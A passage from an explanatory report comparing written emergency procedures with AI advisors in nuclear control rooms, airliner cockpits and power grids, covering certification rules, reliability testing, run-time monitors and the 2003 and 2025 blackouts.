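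*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* also lists common problems with procedures. Some operators followed the wording of a procedure without considering its purpose, and even waited for the plant's state to get worse so that a written condition would apply. Others did not read or monitor the page of conditions that apply throughout a procedure. The paper cautions that the hardest scenarios are rare in reality.

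*Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reviews more than 250 Halden simulator runs by 60 crews. In one experiment, crews that shared information and thought beyond the procedure diagnosed complex failures faster, but doing so made no difference in standard scenarios. In another, with US operators, every crew handled something inappropriately in every scenario. Bye also found it hard to blame a single cause, because better training could often have made up for a poor procedure or display.

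### Computerized procedures and diagnostic programs

Computerized procedures can prevent some of these mistakes. Converse's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II* (1995) tested eight pairs of licensed operators in a scaled-down reactor facility. During accidents, the operators made half as many errors with computerized procedures as with paper ones, but took longer to start a procedure. As with Boeing's electronic checklist, much of the benefit can come from fixed software that tracks the crew's place in the procedure and monitors conditions.

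Computerized procedures cannot correct a false input by themselves. In the US feedwater scenario, one using the same flow reading would also have indicated that the steam generators were receiving water. *AutoGraph* (2025) proposes a way to execute procedures automatically in digital control rooms. That could save operators time, but it might also give them less reason to look at the readings themselves, as automatic checklists did for some pilots.

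A diagnostic program could instead look for readings that do not fit together. The NRC sponsored an early example, the Cognitive Environment Simulation, which researchers built to model how operators think. Roth and colleagues report that, when given the leak outside containment, it used much the same evidence as crews of training instructors. The program detected disturbances sooner and traced their implications more thoroughly. This may be partly because the crews were busy carrying out procedures, which the program did not have to do. Its developers tried to add procedures but did not finish.

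Newer designs separate diagnosis from explanation. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system, demonstrated on a molten salt facility, in which a physics-based tool diagnoses faults and a language model explains the results and answers operators' questions. If the diagnosis is wrong, the language model could still explain it persuasively.

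Regulators have mostly given general guidance so far. In a joint 2024 paper, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States advised developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how independently the system acts. By that standard, a program that suggests which gauge to check needs less scrutiny than one that starts or stops a safety pump.

None of these tests gave licensed nuclear operators a wrong diagnosis from a program. The chemical plant experiment by Amazu and colleagues used mostly students. The Halden test with false gauges is closer in one respect, because trained crews had to reject misleading information that they could have detected from other readings. Only one crew in ten rejected it and acted in time. A plant that adds an AI advisor should not assume that its operators will catch most of the advisor's mistakes.

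Symptom-based procedures could make those mistakes less dangerous. If an advisor named the wrong fault, the crew would still be monitoring core cooling and the other functions, and could follow written instructions to restore them. This protection would be weaker if the advisor and the function display used the same faulty sensor, or if the crew had already taken an irreversible step the advisor recommended.

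### What a cockpit does not have

When the goal is to keep the reactor core cool, symptom-based design largely overcomes the objection that nobody can write a procedure for every combination of failures, because the crew only needs a way to restore each function, whatever the cause. The objection still holds for finding a leak quickly, choosing between two threatened functions or recognising a false reading. Crews that did well at these tasks had usually understood the failure.

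Reactor crews also have advantages that make it safer to act before diagnosing the problem. The crews in Roth and colleagues' study had four or five members, including a supervisor and usually a technical advisor who could step back from the procedure. An airliner normally has two pilots, and one of them has to fly. Qantas Flight 32 had five pilots in the cockpit, so it was staffed more like a control room than most flights are. In an NRC study of eight crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland, however, the effects of crew size also depended on the type of plant.

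Time is another advantage. In the US feedwater scenario, a crew that shut the reactor down promptly had 45 minutes to start bleed and feed, while one that waited for the automatic shutdown had 13. All four crews shut it down early themselves, which they could do without knowing why the feedwater had stopped. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes from the first sign of trouble to impact.

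Shutting down a reactor does not end the emergency, because radioactive decay still produces about 6 percent of the full heat output at first. Decay heat melted much of the core at Three Mile Island. But the crew can keep the reactor shut down and concentrate on cooling it. An aircraft has no equivalent to shutdown until it has landed, and it burns fuel while the crew delays.

Pilots have some symptom-based procedures, such as the A330 procedure for unreliable airspeed, which crews can follow without finding out which probe has failed. Similar procedures could protect other basic functions, such as cabin pressure. They would help less with choosing a runway for a damaged aircraft, because that choice depends on exactly which functions the crew cannot restore.

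## Why adaptive advisors are hard to certify

An advisor that helped a crew choose a runway for a damaged aircraft would first need a regulator's approval. Regulators have decades of experience approving fixed rules, because engineers can state in advance what each rule should do and then test whether it does. They are still developing methods for programs that learn their behaviour from data, so far mainly for functions whose failure would do limited harm.

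### How regulators approve a fixed-logic aid

The manufacturer first lists the ways a function could fail, including by showing false information, and classifies each failure by the severity of its effect. Under the FAA's rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, more severe failures must be less likely, and FAA guidance gives the numerical limits. EASA, the European regulator, uses the same scale. Each class corresponds to a design assurance level, which determines how strictly the manufacturer has to develop the software.

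| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D |
| Major | Much more work, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to cope, or a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

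Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks, but a programming error is there from the first flight and causes harm whenever certain inputs trigger it. Manufacturers therefore follow a development standard, DO-178C, instead of calculating a failure rate for software. The standard sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Much of this work consists of tracing each requirement to the code and the tests. Suppose the system must show an amber message when a hydraulic reservoir holds less than 3.5 litres, except during part of the takeoff. An engineer can point to the lines of code that do this, and testers can try 3.4 and 3.6 litres, both during that part of the takeoff and outside it. At level C and above, they also check that their tests have run every statement in the program, which exposes code that can't be traced to any requirement.

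This process shows that the program meets its requirements, but a requirement can be unwise. For example, the A330's stall warning stopped below 60 knots by design.

Crew alerts have to meet 14 CFR 25.1322. They must give the crew the information to identify the problem and decide what to do, even when several alerts appear at once, and they must disappear when the condition ends. The system has to rank warnings and cautions by urgency, signal them through at least two senses, such as with a light and a sound, and minimise false and unnecessary alerts. A reviewer can check a finite list of messages against these requirements, but an advisor that composes its own messages has no such list.

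### Where a learned advisor does not fit

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) points out that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which nobody can do for a program that learned its task from examples. The developer chooses the examples and the training method, and training sets thousands or billions of numerical weights.

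Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can directly trace a requirement to the neural network weights that fulfil it. Coverage checks also lose their meaning because every input exercises all of the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing. The engineers add that a trained network is neither random nor unpredictable, since it responds consistently to similar inputs, but it is hard to show that its responses are right. Language models can also be inconsistent, as some handled the same simulated emergency correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

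Testers cannot try every input to an adaptive advisor. If each of the Boeing 747's 455 alerts can be on or off, there are about 10^137 possible patterns, before counting any instrument readings. The same number of patterns is possible with fixed logic, but engineers can divide them into groups that the program treats alike and test the boundaries between groups. For example, the hydraulic message depends on the fluid level and the phase of flight, so a tester can ignore most of the other alerts. A learned advisor may respond to any combination of alerts and has no written boundaries to test.

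Cascades make adaptive advisors even harder to certify because there are few real examples for them to learn from. NASA's Faultfinder project ran short of data even on ordinary engine faults. A developer can simulate cascades, but the simulator produces only damage its designers knew how to model. The burst engine on Qantas 32 did more damage than the regulators' published model predicted, so training data based on that model would have left out a case like it.

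The hazard class is also hard to settle, because it depends on what pilots do with wrong advice. If pilots always caught the error, the advice would only waste their time, and the manufacturer could classify the failure as minor. But in the helicopter experiment, a wrong diagnosis led four of 12 pilots to crash, which is a catastrophic outcome. The acceptable rate for minor failures is a million times higher than for catastrophic ones. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX likewise depended on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly.

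Some adaptive advisors avoid the problems with training data. Faultfinder, for example, used rules and a model that engineers could read. EASA noted in the 2024 edition of its guidance that some applicants were returning to such knowledge-based systems because of aviation's high safety standards. These systems are easier to inspect, but reviewers still have to find out what the rules produce in combination.

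### How much testing would be enough

If reviewers cannot inspect how an advisor reasons, they might try to establish its reliability by running it for long enough. A short calculation shows how long that would take.

Assume that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the test has to be long enough that a system with that rate would pass without a failure only 5 percent of the time:

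e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The limit for a hazardous failure is fewer than one per 10 million hours, so λ is 0.0000001 and the required test time *T* is about 30 million hours. A hundred simulators running day and night would need 34 years. If the advisor failed once during the test, the required time would rise to about 47 million hours.

| Class of failure | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 simulators |
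|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Ordinary software could not pass such a test either, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Manufacturers of fixed-logic aids rely on traceable requirements because testing alone could never be enough at the higher levels. A learned advisor lacks much of that evidence, so testing has to prove more.

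In one respect, counting hours also makes the task look harder than it is. Most flight hours contain no cascade, so they can show whether the advisor stays quiet when nothing is wrong but not whether it diagnoses well. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious cascade occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. To stay below one dangerous recommendation in 10 million hours, the advisor must give one in fewer than 1 percent of cascades. By the same formula, about 300 cascades without a dangerous recommendation would be enough, and a simulator could run them in weeks.

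Those 300 cascades would have to be independent and resemble the ones that crews will meet, in the right proportions, which nobody knows. If test engineers filled the list with variations of familiar failures, the advisor could pass them all and still fail on damage like that to Qantas 32. Someone also has to judge whether each recommendation was dangerous, which is easy when the advisor recommends shutting down the only working engine but much harder when experts disagree about the best order of response.

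### Changing the advisor in service

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. If the developer retrains the advisor, its failure rate may change, and hours from the old version no longer count directly towards the new one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take just over eight years to collect 30 million hours. With an update every month, each version would collect only about 300,000 hours, which is enough for the limit on major failures but a hundredth of the hours needed for the limit on hazardous ones.

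When engineers change one rule in a conventional program, they can trace which other parts depend on it and focus their tests there. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so its developers can't narrow their tests in the same way. They can rerun the simulated cascades overnight, which costs much less than collecting new flight hours. But if they keep adjusting the advisor until it passes the same 300 cases, those cases are no longer a fair sample of the failures it could face, and the developers need new ones.

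An advisor that learned during flight would be the hardest to certify, because each update would create an untested version. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that end up "weakening their original safety profile". EASA told Halldale, an aviation training publisher, that its proposed rules would not permit learning during operations. Developers would have to train the model offline and introduce each update through a documented process, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports.

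Even moving an unchanged model to a different computer can affect its approval. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects the developer to identify which evidence the change affects and reassess it. An airline that relied on an online language model would therefore need control over when the provider replaced it.

### EASA's levels of AI

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much authority they have. Its wider guidance subdivides three of these levels. The cockpit examples here are illustrations, not EASA classifications.

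| Level | Division of work | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI analyses information without dealing directly with the user or contributing to a decision | Software that sorts sensor records in the background |
| 1A | AI adds to what the user perceives | A learned display of the functions the aircraft has lost |
| 1B | AI helps the user choose a decision or action | An advisor that recommends a checklist or an airport |
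| 2A and 2B | AI makes some decisions or takes actions under human oversight | An AI that chooses a checklist and moves the switches |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, but a human can override it | An aircraft that a person supervises from the ground |
| 3B | AI decides and acts, and no human can override it | An aircraft with no human supervision |

Most of the advisors in the experiments would be at Level 1B, since the pilot still decides. The level describes the advisor's authority, and EASA considers the severity of a failure separately because a Level 1B advisor can lead a pilot to shut down the wrong engine. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

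### Learning assurance

EASA replaces much of the missing traceability with learning assurance, a planned set of actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The developer also has to show that the model performs as required, handles disturbed inputs and works on cases outside its training data.

Under learning assurance, the developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, collects data that represent them, trains the model and tests it on separate data. The developer also records how each version was made, so an investigator can trace a fault back to the data or the training. It must then show that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training,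 which makes a W.

EASA also expects two kinds of explanation. Engineers and investigators need technical detail about how the model produced a result, while pilots need an explanation they can use in the moment.

The whole process depends on the declared operating conditions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that these definitions are central to EASA's scheme but lack further guidance. For a camera that looks for runways, the developer can list the weather, light and types of runway. Listing possible cascades would be far harder, and an adaptive advisor is meant to help with the ones nobody listed. If the declared conditions cover only known failures, written procedures may cover them just as well, but if they include any combination of failures, the developer cannot show that the data represent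 them.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale it was concerned that at the edge of those conditions an AI system may stop answering, or may offer an invented solution without telling the user it is invented. Stopping is safer, provided that the crew knows the advisor has stopped and still has the checklists.

### What EASA has proposed and postponed

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposed rules are general requirements for all of aviation, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

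Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies only to Levels 1 and 2 and to systems trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, or unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without them. EASA left reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, for a later extension, along with knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI. The proposal therefore does not yet cover a modern Faultfinder or an advisor based on a language model, the two kinds that come closest to diagnosing an unfamiliar cascade.

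The proposal also limits how critical an AI system may be at first, but it allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

EASA is exploring the postponed techniques in its concept papers, which offer non-binding guidance. On 3 June 2026 it released a draft of the latest edition, Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, knowledge-based AI and Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

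mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes two further changes that matter for advisors. The draft opens a way to use existing language models, under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation. It also introduces a "net safety benefit", under which a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, so this would be the first credit for accidents that an advisor prevents. To earn it, a developer would need good evidence that crews do better with the advisor, and hardly any exists for cascades.

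The rules were still unfinished in September 2026. Public comments on the NPA had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to Ryan. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, still has to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects, and it has already used its concept papers in this way. Halldale quotes the head of training at a flight school, who said that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. That forecast doesn't rule out earlier approval of a Level 1 advisor.

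### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. Its roadmap keeps existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate, and favours starting with low-risk uses. But according to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page, the safety of systems that use machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

In its roadmap, the FAA also rejects treating AI as a crew member. Pilots need to know a system's modes and malfunctions, and the FAA argues that treating the system as a person gives a false impression of how it will fail. Doing so also blurs responsibility, which the agency assigns to the designer.

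In one example of the American approach, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results to the FAA, and the two agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe this as proof that manufacturers can certify new algorithms under current processes.

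The example is very different from a cascade. Collins chose the function for its low criticality, and it has level D. The network also replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers should be able to calculate the right altitude and compare the network's output with it. A cascade that nobody has seen before usually has no established answer to use for that comparison.

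SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are drafting a standard to give both regulators a common method. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first edition will cover only supervised learning, without adaptation in service, up to level C. A manufacturer must still classify the hazards first, and cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B.

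These limits roughly match the table of testing hours. Testing alone might support a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, but it soon becomes impractical as the limit gets stricter. The standards committee set its limit because it had not agreed on guidance for the higher levels, not because of this calculation.

| | EASA | FAA | Joint standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | General rules first, then each area of aviation | Existing rules, with agreements for each project | One development process for machine learning |
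| Learning in service | Not permitted | Excluded from the first approvals | Outside the first edition |
| Criticality | No AI components at level A or B at first | Start with low-risk functions, such as level D | Up to level C |
| Human factors | Part of the proposal | Existing rules for automation | Outside the first edition |
| Status in autumn 2026 | Responses to comments pending | Roadmap and individual projects | Draft |

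The standard's omission of human factors is a serious gap for an advisor. A developer could meet every objective in the standard without putting a pilot in a simulator, although other rules may still require it. The standard and a separate report on human factors are both drafts, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for both. The standard's earlier target, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, was June 2026.

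EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support its rules, while the FAA thinks it concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of how far a model's outputs differ from the expected ones, how much they change when an input changes slightly, and what the model does outside its intended conditions. For an advisor used during a cascading failure, the last measurement would be the most valuable and probably the hardest to obtain.

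### Approved alerts that did not help

Supporters of adaptive advisors can fairly object that regulators never required comparable evidence that existing aids help crews. Airbus and Boeing did not have to show that a pilot could combine the limits from a dozen checklists. A manufacturer can meet the rule on alerts without measuring whether crews make the right decisions.

Mumaw writes that, in his experience, evaluations of alerting systems depend heavily on the opinions of pilots and other experts. He says reviewers give considerable credit for simply having an alert and seldom formally examine whether a crew can get from noticing it to completing the right action. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but his account fits Singer and Dekker's experiment, in which pilots disliked the kind of guidance that helped them most.

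The Boeing 737 used a horn to warn both that the cabin was losing pressure and that a setting was wrong for takeoff. In 2005, the crew of Helios Airways Flight 522 mistook the pressure warning for the takeoff warning. All 121 people on board died. In 2011, Boeing added a light to distinguish the two warnings. Reviewers could have traced the pressure warning from requirement to test and found nothing wrong with it.

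This is a good argument for testing fixed aids better, but it doesn't justify approving an advisor on weak evidence. When investigators found the fault in the 737's warning, designers could correct it on every aircraft and know what the new light would do. Designers might not be able to correct one bad answer from a learned advisor without changing its other answers.

Regulators could require the same simulator test for both kinds of aid, and it would be cheap. If half of crews mishandled a set of cascades with the existing aid and a fifth did so with a new one, a test with about 40 crews in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Eighty crews are too few to show that dangerous advice is rarer than one case in 10 million hours, but the test could show whether the advisor is useful enough to justify the effort of finding out.

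### Run-time monitors

Developers may be able to limit the harm from an advisor they cannot fully verify by adding a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks each recommendation before the crew sees it. If a recommendation breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it and shows a written procedure instead. The monitor is simple enough for engineers to approve in the ordinary way.

This works best for actions that a crew cannot undo. Cascades can take countless forms, but only a limited number of controls are irreversible, such as those that shut down an engine or dump fuel. An engineer can write a check for each of these controls without knowing which cascade will occur. In the helicopter experiment, a rule that compared the diagnosis with the torque gauges could have stopped the screen from labeling the good engine as faulty.

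Monitors are much less effective against omissions, such as the dropped steps that were common in the language-model benchmark. In the simulated electrical fire, a monitor could have stopped the model from restoring power, but it would not have turned off the forgotten battery. A monitor could check the advice for missing steps by comparing it with the complete procedure, but if a suitable procedure exists, the crew could use it directly.

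Another type of monitor silences the advisor when the situation does not resemble the training data. This would prevent some invented answers, but it would also remove the advisor during the unfamiliar cascades it was installed to handle. A looser setting would keep the advisor available but let more bad advice through, and developers would have few real cascades to help them choose the setting.

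Monitors and advisors can also fail together. If an advisor gives dangerous advice in one cascade in 100 and the monitor misses one in ten of those recommendations, the crew sees dangerous advice in one cascade in 1,000. But the monitor's miss rate has to be measured on cases where the advisor is wrong, and the monitor may miss nearly all of the errors caused by a sensor they share.

EASA is considering monitors as one way to meet its requirements. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The developer would have to show what the monitor prevents.

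### Restricting the advisor to approved procedures

If the AI can only choose among approved procedures, reviewers can work out in advance what would happen if it chose the wrong one. The largest handbook in Burian's sample had 383 checklists, so there are 146,306 ways to pair a right checklist with a wrong one. Software could filter out the harmless pairs, and engineers could concentrate on the harmful ones.

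Air Transat 236 involved such a pair, since the procedure for a fuel imbalance can send fuel to a leak. Engineers could add a fixed rule that withholds this procedure until the crew has compared the remaining fuel with the flight plan. They could also have the AI show two likely procedures and the reading that distinguishes them. Neither measure would help a crew facing a failure that has no procedure.

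A learned advisor may be better suited to planning the landing than to changing the aircraft's systems. The advisor could rank airports while conventional software calculates the landing distance and rules out runways that are too short. A bad ranking would still matter if the aircraft were on fire or short of fuel, so the manufacturer could not assume that the hazard is minor.

AI may be easiest to use in the manufacturer's office. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need their own qualification if people fully and independently verify the output. A program that searches handbooks for contradictory checklists could meet this condition, as long as engineers checked every contradiction it reported and did not assume it had found them all.

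## Choosing aids for power grids and other critical infrastructure

When a part fails on an aircraft, the systems that depend on it stop working, but the damage often stops there. When a line fails on a power grid, its electricity shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload. Relays, which disconnect equipment to protect it, can then spread the failure even when they work as designed. Neighbouring companies each run part of the network, so operators in one control room may see only part of the cascade. Unlike pilots, however, grid operators can cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, which is called shedding load.

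Two blackouts show how differently cascades can unfold. In Ohio in August 2003, operators had about an hour to act and suitable written procedures, but did not realise they had an emergency. In Spain in April 2025, operators recognised a problem and followed a protocol to treat it. About ten minutes later, the grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

### August 2003: procedures that nobody opened

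Shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, but nothing warned the operators that their alarms had stopped working. The main server failed at 14:41. The stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the operators.

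At 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then the major lines began to go:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Touched a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Touched a tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Touched a tree |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star | Over 120% | Relay reacted to high current and low voltage |

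Outsiders noticed signs of trouble before FirstEnergy did. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there were no alarms and therefore no problem. A nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. At 15:42, a FirstEnergy operator finally told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers".

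FirstEnergy's written procedures covered overloads and low voltage well, including instructions to adjust generators and cut off customers. The operators followed none of them because, for most of the afternoon, they did not know the grid needed these actions.

The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the wider blackout, which spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. But elsewhere in its report, it wrote that 15:46 may already have been too late. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and its plan for rotating outages involved sending people out to operate switches. Even if an advisor had been right to recommend load shedding at 15:50, the recommendation might have come too late to help.

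Grid operators already had adaptive advisors in 2003, though operators didn't call them AI. A state estimator combines measurements with a mathematical model to estimate the voltages and flows across a network. Contingency analysis then simulates the loss of each important line or generator to find what would overload, and the possible results are too numerous to list beforehand.

MISO, the regional organisation responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid, had both tools. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a poor result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected the status, forgot to turn the automatic runs back on, and went to lunch. When the runs resumed, the estimator could not reach a solution because the status of a different line was wrong. It did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade spread out of control.

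When an estimator gives no result, operators can at least see that something is wrong. Another MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, kept giving results based on old information. Its data still showed the Harding–Chamberlin line in service, so it did not predict the overload that would follow if Hanna–Juniper failed. Hanna–Juniper failed 27 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin.

AEP and PJM, another regional coordinator, spotted an overload and began arranging to cut scheduled power transfers by 350 megawatts, which normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. The Task Force found that the cut would have had little effect because most of the power on the overloaded line was going to local customers. It used a calculator that had been available that afternoon. An advisor that tested the cut first could have recommended shedding load instead.

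An AI program that read FirstEnergy's raw data could also have reported the lines that were out of service and linked them to the phone calls. But a fixed alarm that sounded when the alarm software stopped would have dealt with the original problem, and FirstEnergy did not have one. An AI program running on the same two servers would have failed along with the alarms.

### April 2025: a remedy that raised the voltage

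The blackout in Spain and Portugal began with high voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, a component of alternating current that delivers no net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down.

On 28 April 2025, power flows on the Iberian grid began to oscillate shortly after 12:03 and again at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France followed a shared protocol, which included reducing exports and reconnecting lines. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) confirms that these measures damped the oscillations, but they also left the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range.

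At 12:32 it began to climb. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when some of them reduced their output, they also absorbed less. The voltage rose further, and other plants disconnected to protect themselves. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
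| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several regions begin to disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

More than 50 million people lost power.

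Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but at 12:32 about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and they had no time to reconnect them manually. The automatic defence plans worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly to counter a shortage of generation by cutting off customers, which can push the voltage even higher.

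ENTSO-E's panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. This control follows fixed logic, and in the last 80 seconds it would have had a far better chance of working than any advisor whose advice an operator first had to accept. The panel also wants defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

An advisor might have been more useful earlier in the day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors and reconnected five lines. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so its latest results may be out of date after a burst of switching. A program that simulated each action before the operator took it could have warned how little margin the damping measures would leave.

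Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities that own power plants, paid for the review by EPRI, an American research institute. They have an interest in how investigators divide the blame between generators and the grid operator. EPRI also worked from the panel's earlier factual report and acknowledged that public reports did not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. According to pv magazine, one gap the final report identified was that operators could not see in real time how far generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid required.

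The simulation would also have needed data that nobody had. Many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements, and operators could not see most small rooftop solar systems, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose. An advisor that assumed the required settings could have wrongly classified the grid as safe. The 49-member expert panel took almost 11 months to establish what had happened.

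Operators would have needed less information to follow a simple precautionary rule. By about 10:30, high voltage had already caused some large customers to disconnect. EPRI notes that grid operators elsewhere commonly respond to such signs by running the system more conservatively, for example by starting hydroelectric plants that can control voltage quickly. Operators can follow such a rule without finding the cause, as they can with a nuclear plant's symptom-based procedures.

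Advisors may be more useful after a collapse, when operators have hours to plan. Spain's transmission system was not fully back until about 04:00 the next day, and several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants failed. Choosing which plants and lines to reconnect next is like choosing a runway for a damaged aircraft, because the best choice depends on what still works. But some generators and local network companies lost their voice communications during the restoration, so an advisor running on a distant server might also have been unreachable.

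### Where AI is in use and what officials advise

Power grids, water systems and factories run on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in these systems, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its examples mix established uses with potential ones:

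| Part of the system | Example of AI use | Usual type of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads | Small predictive models |
| Control of one process | Warning operators of early signs of equipment trouble | Predictive models |
| Supervision of a whole site | Forecasting maintenance, recommending actions to operators | Predictive models |
| Business networks | Analysing exported data, organising work | Language models and agents |

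Language models therefore tend to be used furthest from the equipment. Vendors are also building AI into the equipment, including models that predict a grid's frequency. Some of these products need an internet connection.

CISA gives no accuracy figures for any of these uses. Its one detailed example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional, and the 25 percent cut in downtime is a target. A prediction of wear a month ahead is also much easier to check than a diagnosis made during a cascade, because a technician can inspect the generator before anyone relies on the prediction. A company that wants an advisor for emergencies would need fault-diagnosis results from its own kind of plant, including faults that the developer did not choose.

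The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies do not rule out recommendations to a human operator, but they warn that false information could lead that operator into unsafe conditions.

Their other advice includes several points that bear on the choice between a procedure and an advisor:

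- Consider whether an established, simpler tool would do the job before choosing AI.
- Set limits on performance and safety beyond which the plant returns to non-AI systems.
- Train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or voltage sensor.
- Add the AI's own failures to the plant's safety and incident procedures.
- Require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

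The agencies also tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose an advisor checks a plant every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks. It would raise about 86 false alarms in a 30-day month. If a real emergency occurred once a month, an operator would learn to expect alarms to be false.

In their voluntary principles, the agencies rely heavily on human oversight, which they say helps to catch AI errors. The experiments with pilots suggest that it catches only some of them. The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, which would weaken their oversight over time.

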